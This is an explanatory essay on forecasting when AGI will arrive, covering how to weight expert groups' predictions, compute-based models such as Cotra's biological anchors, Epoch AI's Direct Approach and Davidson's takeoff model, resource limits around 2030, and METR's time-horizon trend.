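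Weighting by recency needs only the dates of the forecasts and a rate at which they lose value. Nobody has estimated that rate, so the analyst has to choose one, and a simple choice is to halve the weight for each year of age. When the same kind of people have been surveyed again, replacing the old forecast is better than discounting it. LEAP surveyed superforecasters in 2026, so there is little reason to give the 2022 answers any weight, provided the analyst corrects for the different definition.

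Weighting by person requires a count of the forecasters in each group, ideally without duplicates. The table applies this rule and the recency rule to Todd's groups as of October 2026. For researchers, the count is the 1,714 whom AI Impacts asked about HLMI in 2023, but the forecast date is that of the December 2024 survey. Each Metaculus response counts as one person.

| Group | Equal weights | By person | Halved for each year of age |
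|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | 20% | Not counted | 22% |
| Published AI researchers | 20% | 46% | 21% |
| Metaculus users | 20% | 53% | 47% |
| XPT superforecasters | 20% | 1% | 5% |
| Samotsvety | 20% | Under 1% | 6% |

Weighting by person is almost the same as averaging only Metaculus and the researchers' survey. It would be right if everyone's errors were independent, but members of a group share errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, eight people count as about 1.8 independent forecasters and 2,000 people count as 2.0, so members beyond the first few add hardly anything. That is a good reason to weight by group, and it makes it less strange that a Samotsvety member then has 250 times as much influence as a Metaculus user.

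### When experts are peers

Philosophers have debated a similar problem, usually with two people. In an example from David Christensen, friends split a restaurant bill, and two of them work out each person's share in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Both have seen the same bill, and they are equally good at arithmetic. Most people agree that each should become much less confident and consider the other's answer about as likely to be right as their own.

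On the equal weight view, which Christensen and Adam Elga defended, peers who disagree should give each other's judgments as much weight as their own. Two people are peers on a question if they have equally good evidence and are equally good at judging it. For Elga, someone is your peer if, before hearing the answers, you would have thought the two of you equally likely to be right if you disagreed. Thomas Kelly has objected that the original evidence still matters. If one person reasoned well from it and the other badly, he argues, they shouldn't have to meet in the middle just because they looked equally competent beforehand.

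The equal weight view gives only limited support to averaging the AGI groups, because the groups have different evidence. An executive who has watched an unreleased model do a week's work has evidence that a superforecaster lacks, while the superforecaster may know more about how often confident predictions of new technology fail. They aren't peers in the sense that the restaurant example requires. Even two equally skilled forecasters with separate evidence needn't settle on the midpoint of their forecasts, as the discussion of extremizing showed.

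An analyst who averages the groups also differs from the diners because she is an outsider deciding whom to trust. She should give the groups equal weight only if she has no more reason to trust one than another. That can be true even if the groups aren't equally good, but it stops being true when she learns something relevant, such as that one group's answers are four years old.

Christensen argues that a person should judge how reliable someone is without relying on the reasoning in dispute. If two diners calculate their shares of a bill and get different answers, one can't dismiss the other as bad at arithmetic because of her answer. Similarly, an analyst who expects AGI soon can't treat a forecast of 2060 as proof that the forecasters don't understand AI.

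### The charge of selective weighting

Todd faced an accusation of this kind in 2025, after he posted his case for AGI by 2030 on an effective altruism forum. The article opened with the short timelines of three company heads, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. One reader called that a weak opening, because company heads have strong incentives to predict fast progress. The reader added that nobody takes cryptocurrency executives very seriously on the future of cryptocurrency. Another reader cited the much later dates from the researchers' survey and the superforecasters.

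Todd answered that the superforecasters had made their estimates in 2022 and had badly misjudged the growth of compute. He added that they didn't seem to know much about AI and had earned their status by forecasting near-term political questions. He agreed that their forecast deserved consideration, but called it pretty weak evidence. He also gave little weight to the researchers' survey, because publishing AI papers and forecasting are different skills.

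A reader then asked why, in that case, Todd had quoted Altman, Amodei and Hassabis at all. The reader complained that he played down expert opinion when it challenged his thesis and played it up when it helped.

Elsewhere in the discussion, Todd said he wouldn't completely defer to company leaders or ignore them, and that he thought they were most worth listening to about specific capabilities due within two or three years. He compared this to asking the car industry how fast cars will be in five years. He added that he was critical of relying on the leaders' forecasts and that his argument didn't depend on them. The article was meant to start from their claims and then examine the evidence.

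That is a fair defence of the article, most of which is a bottom-up argument that would hold without the quotations. It is a weaker defence of how he treats the groups. He objects to the researchers mainly because they lack forecasting expertise, yet his own summary table in 80,000 Hours lists the same weakness for company leaders. He does have a separate reason to favour the leaders, who have been among the most accurate about recent progress. But after a few years of surprisingly fast progress, the people with the shortest timelines were bound to look best, whether they had insight or were just habitually optimistic.

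Todd's review of expert forecasts is more even-handed, but it doesn't specify how much "some weight" is, so he could adjust the weights to get the answer he wants. His critics could do the same in the other direction, by discounting company leaders' forecasts because of their incentives and overlooking the age of the superforecasters' forecasts.

### Fixing the weights first

Choosing the weights before seeing the forecasts lets an analyst favour some groups without being swayed by what they predicted. She would write down the event and date, the list of groups, the rule for splitting or merging them, the weights with a reason for each, and the pooling rule before looking up the probabilities.

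Most people who care about AGI timelines have already seen the main forecasts, so they can't set the weights without knowing what each group predicted. They could ask a colleague who doesn't follow the subject to set the weights from descriptions of the groups that leave out the forecasts. They could also test whether their own weights depend on the forecasts by imagining the predictions reversed. If company leaders had predicted AGI in 2060 and superforecasters had said 2029, would the leaders' financial interest still matter as much, and would a survey from 2022 still seem too old to use?

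The rule needs one exception, because an answer can reveal a mistake. If a diner says each person's share is larger than the whole bill, her friends can ignore her answer. A timeline forecast can contradict itself in a similar way, for example by assigning a lower probability to AGI by 2100 than to AGI by 2070. The analyst should decide in advance which contradictions will reduce a group's weight, and apply the same check to every group. An unusually early or late date wouldn't count as a contradiction.

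She should publish the equal-weighted result next to her own. In the four-group example, doubling the first group's weight relative to the others raises the pooled forecast from 31% to 37%, the same increase as splitting that group in two. Readers who see both figures can decide whether her reasons justify the extra six points.

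## Building a timeline from compute requirements

A forecaster can estimate when AGI will arrive without relying on expert groups by asking how much computation it would take to train one and when a developer will have that much. The best-known models of this kind are Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors (2020), Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) and Tom Davidson's model of AI speeding up its own research (2023). All three are outdated as forecasts because newer data have replaced many of their inputs. People still use the procedure behind them, and the models show which inputs it is most sensitive to.

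### The procedure

Researchers measure training compute in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations, so forecasters usually use effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, a training run of 10^26 operations at the end of that year has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 operations, measured from the start of the year.

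A forecast based on effective compute takes six steps.

1. Put a probability distribution on the effective compute that AGI needs, assuming the algorithms of the base year. Nobody knows this number to within a factor of a thousand, so the distribution has to cover many powers of ten.
2. Project how much developers will spend on the largest training run.
3. Project hardware price-performance, or how many operations a dollar buys.
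4. Multiply spending by price-performance to get the number of operations available each year.
5. Project algorithmic efficiency and multiply by that too.
6. Draw values for all these quantities many times over, and find the share of draws in which supply has passed need by each year.

If supply grows at a steady rate, a single draw needs only one formula:

years until the need is met = log(need / supply now) / log(yearly growth factor)

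The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the compute required for AGI, so an error in that requirement moves the date less than one might expect. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a requirement ten times larger delays AGI by only about ten months. An error in the growth rate affects the forecast more because it compounds every year.

### Biological anchors

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, written for Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, Cotra (2020) forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world roughly as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody had trained such a system, so she used biology to estimate how much compute training one would take. She weighted each estimate, or "anchor", by how plausible she found it.

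| Anchor | What determines the compute needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of seconds to minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with tasks of hours to days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with tasks of weeks to years | 15% |
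| Genome | Training a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems over evolutionary history | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are far too low, as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains.

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to reproduce. Cotra's central estimate was that a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Over thirty years, or about 10^9 seconds, that comes to 10^24 operations. The neural network anchors are higher because today's networks need far more examples than a child does. They also depend on how long the network must act before it gets feedback. If that takes a day instead of a second, each example takes 86,400 times as much computation. Across all the anchors, the estimates ranged from about 10^24 to about 10^52 operations.

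Cotra then projected spending, hardware prices and efficiency. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) reports that she originally estimated roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, with a median of about 2050. By 2022 she had moved her own median to about 2040.

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post looking back at the report, Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. Her large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year. The retrospective puts the actual improvement at about 200%. She also made smaller errors in the same direction, and effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Growth of ten powers of ten takes 18 years at the slower rate and less than ten years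 at the faster one.

Cotra said she spent less time on efficiency than on any other main input. She relied mostly on a study of image classifiers in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She then lowered that rate, partly because researchers can aim directly at a simple benchmark but not at transformative AI. Later research suggested that she should have raised it instead, because efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where the easy gains aren't used up, and the image task was easy.

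The strange choice of anchors mattered much less. Astral Codex Ten reports that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the one based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. The cancellation may be due to good judgement or luck.

Cotra's weights amount to a linear pool of rival hypotheses, with the anchors in place of expert groups. They allow for uncertainty about how much compute is needed, but she treated efficiency and the rate at which computation gets cheaper as fixed numbers. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher at Apollo Research, criticised this as overconfident. Spreading the compute requirement over 28 powers of ten while fixing the growth rate accounts for uncertainty only in the less important input.

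### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI tried to estimate the compute requirement from measurements of language models. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* first set out the idea and called it very speculative. Epoch AI then turned it into a forecast with its *Direct Approach interactive model*.

The model starts from a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs:

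L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). *N* is how many adjustable numbers the model has, *D* is how many tokens it trains on, and *A* and *B* are constants. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss of *E*, because human writing is never completely predictable. The gap between *L* and *E* measures how far the model is from writing exactly as humans do.

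Epoch AI converts this gap into the amount of text a judge would need to tell whether an expert or a model wrote it. A smaller gap means each token gives the judge less evidence, so halving the gap doubles the text an ideal judge needs. Human judges need about 53 times as much text as an ideal judge, according to the median of a poll inside Epoch AI. Epoch AI reasons that if a whole scientific paper isn't long enough for a judge to identify the model, the model can do the work of writing one, and that automating science would be transformative.

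Epoch AI's Direct Approach depends on how long a text must be before a judge can reliably tell whether a model or a human wrote it. A typical paper has about 5,600 tokens, but Epoch AI used an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for this length. Doubling the length requires halving the gap between the model's predictions and ideal ones, which takes about 90 times as much computation with the best balance between model size and data. The range of lengths therefore covers about 13 powers of ten in compute. The approach uses a measured scaling law instead of guesses about brains, but its estimate depends just as heavily on a guess about judges.

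Epoch AI treated the result as a soft upper limit, since someone may find a way to automate research that takes less compute than imitating human text this closely. It therefore shifted the whole distribution towards 10^25 operations, about the size of the largest training run at the time. It multiplied each requirement's distance from 10^25, measured in powers of ten, by five sevenths, so a requirement of 10^32 operations became 10^30. It also lowered the probability of requirements that existing models had already met.

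On the supply side, it capped spending on a single run at between 0.0137% and 1.46% of world output, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion in 2023. The version revised in January 2024 gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, with a median of 2029. (Growth rates taken from the XPT forecasters give later dates, but *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the model still implies transformative AI by 2070.)

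The model gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2025. Since that didn't happen, its 57% chance of arrival by 2030 becomes 52%. Epoch AI said the output wasn't its overall view, and the model doesn't account for obstacles other than compute.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Cotra and Epoch AI extended past growth rates into the future. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, also for Open Philanthropy, lets the growth rates respond to AI. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe the feedback loops. Better AI automates more tasks, which attracts investment and pays for larger training runs. It also speeds up hardware research, which makes computation cheaper, and helps find better algorithms sooner. These loops are counteracted by the growing difficulty of making each new discovery.

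Davidson focused on the period between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could do all of them. His best guess, according to the abstract published by Open Philanthropy, is that the second system needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports his estimate that going from the first to the second takes about three years.

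Most of that speed comes from the feedback. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* puts the original model's growth in effective compute at about 2.5-fold a year. If that rate had stayed fixed, a 10,000-fold increase would have taken ten years.

Adding the feedback moved the median for AGI from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. But the feedback can't explain why Cotra's dates now look late, because it had barely begun by early 2026. John Crox later put Epoch AI's newer figures for compute and efficiency into Davidson's model and got AGI in 2030. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* makes the same kind of revision, with growth of about 12-fold a year. Both use Epoch AI's data, so they count as one piece of evidence. They show how the model behaves with better inputs, but they still rely on Davidson's guess of a 10,000-fold gap.

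### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and the two compute requirements are arbitrary. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in 2025. It also estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. 80,000 Hours estimates that efficiency improves 3-fold a year. Effective compute therefore grows 15-fold a year.

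If AGI needs 10^30 operations, supply has to grow 2,000-fold. At 15-fold growth per year, that takes log 2,000 / log 15, or 2.8 years, so supply reaches the requirement in 2028. If AGI needs 10^34 operations, supply has to grow 20 million-fold, which takes 6.2 years and moves the date to 2031.

Suppose growth falls to 2-fold a year after the fifth year. Effective compute will have grown about 759,000-fold by then and must grow another 26-fold. That takes 4.7 years at the slower rate, for a total of 9.7 years. The slowdown doesn't affect the smaller requirement, because developers meet it before the slowdown begins.

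A forecaster can spread her uncertainty over a range of requirements instead of choosing between the two. Suppose she thinks the most likely requirement is 10^34 and uses a bell curve over powers of ten, with a standard deviation of four. If AGI doesn't exist yet, she can rule out the part of the curve below 5 × 10^26, which leaves a 13% chance that supply passes the requirement within 2.8 years and a 48% chance within 6.2 years. With the slowdown, reaching a 48% chance takes 9.7 years.

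The efficiency rate is less certain than the growth rate of training compute. Epoch AI's 90% range for compute growth is 4-fold to 6-fold a year, and using either end of that range changes the 6.2-year estimate only to 5.8 or 6.8 years. Published estimates of the efficiency rate differ much more.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the estimate | Years to 10^30 | Years to 10^34 | Years to 10^34 with slowdown |
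|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Cotra's assumption | 4.1 | 9.0 | 15.8 |
| 1.7-fold | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 3.6 | 7.9 | 13.9 |
| 2.5-fold | Computer vision, central estimate used by Epoch AI | 3.0 | 6.6 | 11.0 |
| 3-fold | 80,000 Hours | 2.8 | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| 6-fold | Computer vision, top of the 80% range | 2.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The assumed rate of efficiency gains hardly affects the forecast date if the compute requirement is small. If the requirement is large and compute growth is about to slow, the assumption can move the date by more than a decade, because slower efficiency gains leave more of the requirement to be met after growth has slowed.

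Forecasters can also misjudge efficiency by overlooking the base year. The example's compute requirement is based on 2025 algorithms, while Cotra's is based on 2020 algorithms. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a 2020 requirement of 10^34 falls to about 4 × 10^31 by 2025. Comparing Cotra's figure with today's training runs without that correction will put AGI two years too late.

### Todd's case for AGI by 2030

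Todd (2025), in *The case for AGI by 2030*, the April 2025 version of his bottom-up argument, doesn't estimate a need at all. He asks what has been making AI better and whether it can continue. He names four drivers:

- **Larger base models.** Developers train a model on more text with more computation, which gives it broad knowledge and basic reasoning.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones.
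- **Longer thinking.** A model that reasons reliably can work on a question for longer before its mistakes pile up. Todd estimates that GPT-4o could usefully think for about a minute and its successor o1 for about an hour.
- **Agent scaffolding.** Software around the model gives it memory, tools and a loop for revising its plans, so that it can carry out long tasks.

Small gains in reliability can have large effects on long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 20 steps in a row 12% of the time. At 99% accuracy per step, it succeeds 82% of the time.

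Todd estimates the size of the coming improvement by comparing it with the jump from GPT-2, which struggled to stay on topic for more than a few paragraphs, to GPT-4, which could pass college entrance exams. Effective compute grew about 300,000-fold between the two models. Growth of 12-fold a year, 4-fold from compute and 3-fold from efficiency, would produce nearly the same increase again in the five years after GPT-4's release in 2023. This argument doesn't require guessing how many operations would match a brain, but it also doesn't establish that a second jump of that size would reach AGI. Todd relies on benchmark trends for that.

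The drivers can't keep growing at this rate for long. Todd's central claim is therefore that either AI becomes good enough by about 2030 to pay for its own growth and do much of its own research, or progress slows.

Each year of fast compute growth before a slowdown adds much more to the probability of reaching AGI than a year after it. Suppose the compute needed for AGI is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range of ten orders of magnitude. If available compute grows 15-fold a year, it covers 1.18 orders of magnitude annually, so each year carries about a 12% chance of reaching the requirement. If it grows 2-fold a year, it covers 0.3, and the chance falls to 3%. The median forecast can therefore move many years later if fast growth ends just before the cumulative probability reaches 50%.

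At one point, Todd overstates how sharply progress would slow. *The case for AGI by 2030* claims that if compute and efficiency each grew by 50% a year instead of 3-fold, a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of 2.5. But effective compute, the product of the two, would then grow 2.25-fold a year (1.5 × 1.5), and the leap would take just under seven years. Fourteen years is about right only if effective compute grows by 50% a year. The October 2026 revision gives a more accurate estimate, that two years' progress would take five to seven years.

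### The limits around 2030, checked against 2026

**Money.** In 2025 Todd expected companies to be able to afford $10 billion training runs by 2028, with the next tenfold increase costing hundreds of billions. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. At that rate Anthropic would be spending $1 trillion a year by about the end of 2028, so its spending growth has to slow at roughly the time Todd named.

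The companies that build most of the data centres are close to the limit of what they can fund from their operations. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, as of June the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow to spend more, but lenders will want to see revenue. Frontier AI revenue of about $100 billion a year can pay for a $10 billion training run but not a $1 trillion one.

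**Chips.** Chip production is closer to limiting compute than when Todd first wrote. In 2025 he thought that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, could comfortably make five times as many of them because phones used most of its advanced capacity. The 2026 revision says AI chips already use about half of that capacity, so their production can double only once before TSMC has to build factories faster. Those factories need machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. If ASML could support only 20% more chips a year from 2029, and each chip improved by 30% a year, available compute would grow by just over 50% a year.

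Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. There are signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant. Training runs have been growing 5-fold a year, which is possible only if they use a larger share of the world's chips or run for longer. If the largest runs grew only as fast as chip supply, reaching the 10^34 required in the worked example would take 8.3 years instead of 6.2.

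There is still some room to concentrate more of the world's chips at a single site. The largest known data centre has the computing power of roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about 5% of the world total, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts at more than 15 million. Epoch AI also reports that the record computing power for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year.

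Todd calculated that AI chips would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 at current sales, so another tenfold increase would take 40%. Worldwide, AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, and by July Epoch AI was putting their use at tens of gigawatts. These figures show fast growth but no limit yet. 80,000 Hours notes that electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it. They may find it harder to get permits and skilled labour by paying more.

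**Researchers.** OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025. If steady progress requires the research workforce to double every one to three years, the supply of researchers will eventually run out, and Todd expects that to begin in the early 2030s. This limit is the hardest to check because nobody has a good count of the people who actually improve AI, and AI systems are starting to do some of their work. A chip shortage would also slow researchers down because they need compute for experiments.

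An earlier study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), examined limits from power, chips, data and delays in moving information between chips. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times as large as Grok 4's, or growth of about 3.3-fold a year from 2025. If efficiency also improved 3-fold a year, the run would be equivalent to about 5 × 10^31 operations in the worked example, well above the smaller requirement and far below the larger one.

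The 2026 figures support Todd's dates for the slowdown, although growth so far has mostly continued. They don't support treating AGI by 2030 and a long delay as the only two outcomes, which Todd considered equally likely in 2025. The revision gives 40% to transformative AI in the next few years, 30% to a middle case in which it comes before 2036 despite slower progress, and 30% to everything else. The middle case makes sense because a system that is nearly good enough in 2030 can still become transformative with progress at half the speed.

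### Do the anchors bear on the real requirement?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could be catastrophic, rejected the anchors altogether in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky argues that brains and computers use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. The compute required for AGI depends on the method, and the people who eventually build it may use one that nobody knows yet. An estimate based on evolution, for instance, became irrelevant once researchers had a training method that needed far less compute than evolutionary search.

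He also found Cotra's median suspicious. Her 2020 report put it at 2050, which fits Platt's law, an old joke among forecasters that people always predict strong AI thirty years ahead. He suggested that a model with so many adjustable guesses can produce whatever date its author finds reasonable.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still thought the report useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he treats it as a rough limit on how long AGI is likely to take. By the time developers can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, they will probably have done so or found a cheaper method. If a better method that is now unknown brought AGI sooner, the limit would still be correct. On Platt's law, he replied that people using the same framework had reached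 medians ranging from 15 years or less to his own 40.

This defence works only if brute force would succeed. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, because he suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up and trained with the methods of 2021, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design had a good chance of working, given enough compute and decades of smaller innovations. If Yudkowsky is right, reaching the estimated amount of compute won't produce AGI, and the anchors don't limit when it will arrive.

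Cotra treated her numbers as a rough central estimate rather than purely as a limit. She thought there were good reasons to believe they were too late, but also reasons to believe they were too early, such as shortages of training data or time spent on testing. As a central estimate, the report was overconfident, since it gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median forecast of early 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten.

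More compute and steadily better algorithms have kept improving AI since 2021, which favours Karnofsky on the method over Yudkowsky, who expected a change of approach. Developers haven't simply scaled up GPT-3, though, because they have also used reinforcement learning and longer thinking. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 looked too late. We can measure growth in effective compute, but until someone builds AGI, we can only guess how much it requires and whether any of the anchors is close.

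## Building a timeline from measured capability trends

Instead of extrapolating compute, which is only an input to AI development, a forecaster can extrapolate what AI systems are able to do. This avoids guessing how much compute AGI needs, but it requires a measure that works for both weak and strong systems. Most benchmarks become too easy too quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that leading ones often saturate within two years, meaning that new systems get almost everything right. METR addresses this problem by measuring an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task.

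### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the original method.

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. METR used 170, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four files, takes a person three seconds. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.
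2. Time skilled people on the tasks. METR recorded more than 800 attempts, by professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks without usable attempts, researchers estimated the length.
3. Have each AI system try each task about eight times, and score the results automatically.
4. Fit a curve to each system's results that relates its chance of success to the length of the task, and find the length at which the chance is 50%.
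5. Plot the horizons on a logarithmic scale against release dates. The slope of a straight line through them gives the doubling time.

The curve in the fourth step is a logistic function:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the system's 50% horizon (the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success), and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A fivefold gap corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86, so a system with a 12-hour horizon would complete 80% of tasks that take people 2.4 hours and 36% of those that take 24 hours. Task lengths and horizons are measured by how long people take. The AI might finish in minutes, and a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can work unattended for 12 hours.

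### The readings and the doubling time

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for several leading systems.

| AI system | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, from 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026 METR refitted the trend on an enlarged suite of 228 tasks and got a shorter doubling time of 89 days for systems released since 2024. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, puts the doubling time since mid-2024 at four months, and points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that this pace multiplies the horizon by eight each year.

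The faster estimates are based on fewer systems and very noisy measurements. Between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 18-fold in 14 months, doubling every 3.4 months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time would be 4.8 months at the low end of that interval and 2.1 months at the high end.

The interval is so wide because METR needs tasks that a system fails as well as tasks it completes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence about where its ability ends. METR therefore treats any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable. Its next major reading, for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, was "at least 16 hours". Forecasters who fit a trend to these data usually leave such readings out, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does when it extrapolates the horizon to a work-year. This keeps unreliable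 estimates out of the forecast, but it also excludes the newest systems.

Other weaknesses affect the horizons more than the trend. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, although only a few people attempted each task and some of them failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included that uncertainty throughout the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ, every horizon would be 2.3 times too long or too short. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more capable people, which might change the doubling time as well as the horizons, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias.

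A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems. A system whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This casts doubt on some of the growth between GPT-4 and o1, but it can't explain the fast growth since o1, whose horizon was already above 30 minutes.

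METR has now extended its measurements to more open-ended tasks and to tasks far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, and that AI systems were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

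### Extrapolating to a target

The calculation is the same as for compute, with a doubling time in place of a yearly growth factor:

years = log₂(target / present horizon) × doubling time in years

Suppose we start from the February 2026 horizon of 12 hours and the target is 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. The horizon must grow 167-fold, which takes 7.4 doublings. The table gives the resulting dates for that target and two others.

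| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (one work-month) | 3.8 | Early 2027 | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (one work-year) | 7.4 | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 6,000 hours (three work-years) | 9.0 | Spring 2028 | Early 2029 | Spring 2031 |

As with compute, an error in the starting level matters less than an error in the growth rate. If every measured horizon were 2.3 times too long, the target would be another 1.2 doublings away, which would add about five months if horizons double every four months. For a target of one work-year, assuming a doubling time of seven months instead of 89 days delays the forecast date by two and a half years.

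Kwa and colleagues made this calculation in 2025 with a target of one work-month. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% range about two years wide. The range covered measurement error, but they warned that most of their uncertainty came from two things it left out: a possible change in the trend and differences between their tasks and real work. They also noted that using only the 2024–2025 trend would move the estimate up to 2027 or even late 2026. Measurements since then have been closer to that faster trend.

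Forecasters have to choose the target themselves, because a trend line doesn't determine it. Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month horizon partly because new employees finish settling in and start to be useful after about a month. They also cited an argument by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, that an AI could found companies and make scientific discoveries if it beat most experts who were given a month for any task. But they cautioned that a one-month horizon on software tasks is a much weaker achievement than a one-month horizon on all tasks.

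Someone else could defend a threshold of one work-year, because research projects often last that long, or several work-years, to allow for the difference between test tasks and real jobs. Moving the threshold from one work-month to three work-years adds 21 months at the four-month doubling rate. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord counts assuming that a particular horizon corresponds to AGI among the common mistakes in AGI forecasting. He says nobody knows which horizon does, even if METR's trend continues perfectly.

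### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second trend comes from Epoch AI's index, which combines scores on about 40 benchmarks from many fields into one number. It uses a method from educational testing to estimate the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together. GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released 13 months later, scores 167, a rise of about 16 points a year. According to Wiblin, the index has grown two to three times as fast since September 2024 as before, though he adds that other analyses of the data show a smaller acceleration.

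In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five index points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If the index rises 16 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. This is consistent with the recent METR trend but doesn't independently confirm it, because the rule comes from systems that METR had already measured.

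The index has no agreed level for AGI. Nguyen and Fithian explain that Epoch AI doesn't tie its scores to anything outside the tests, which allows it to combine so many benchmarks. A score of 190 would therefore show that a system was better than one at 167, but not what work it could do. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has shown that one point on any AI scale is always the same amount of improvement, the way one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. If he is right, the shape of the index's trend line doesn't establish whether AI is improving steadily or speeding up.

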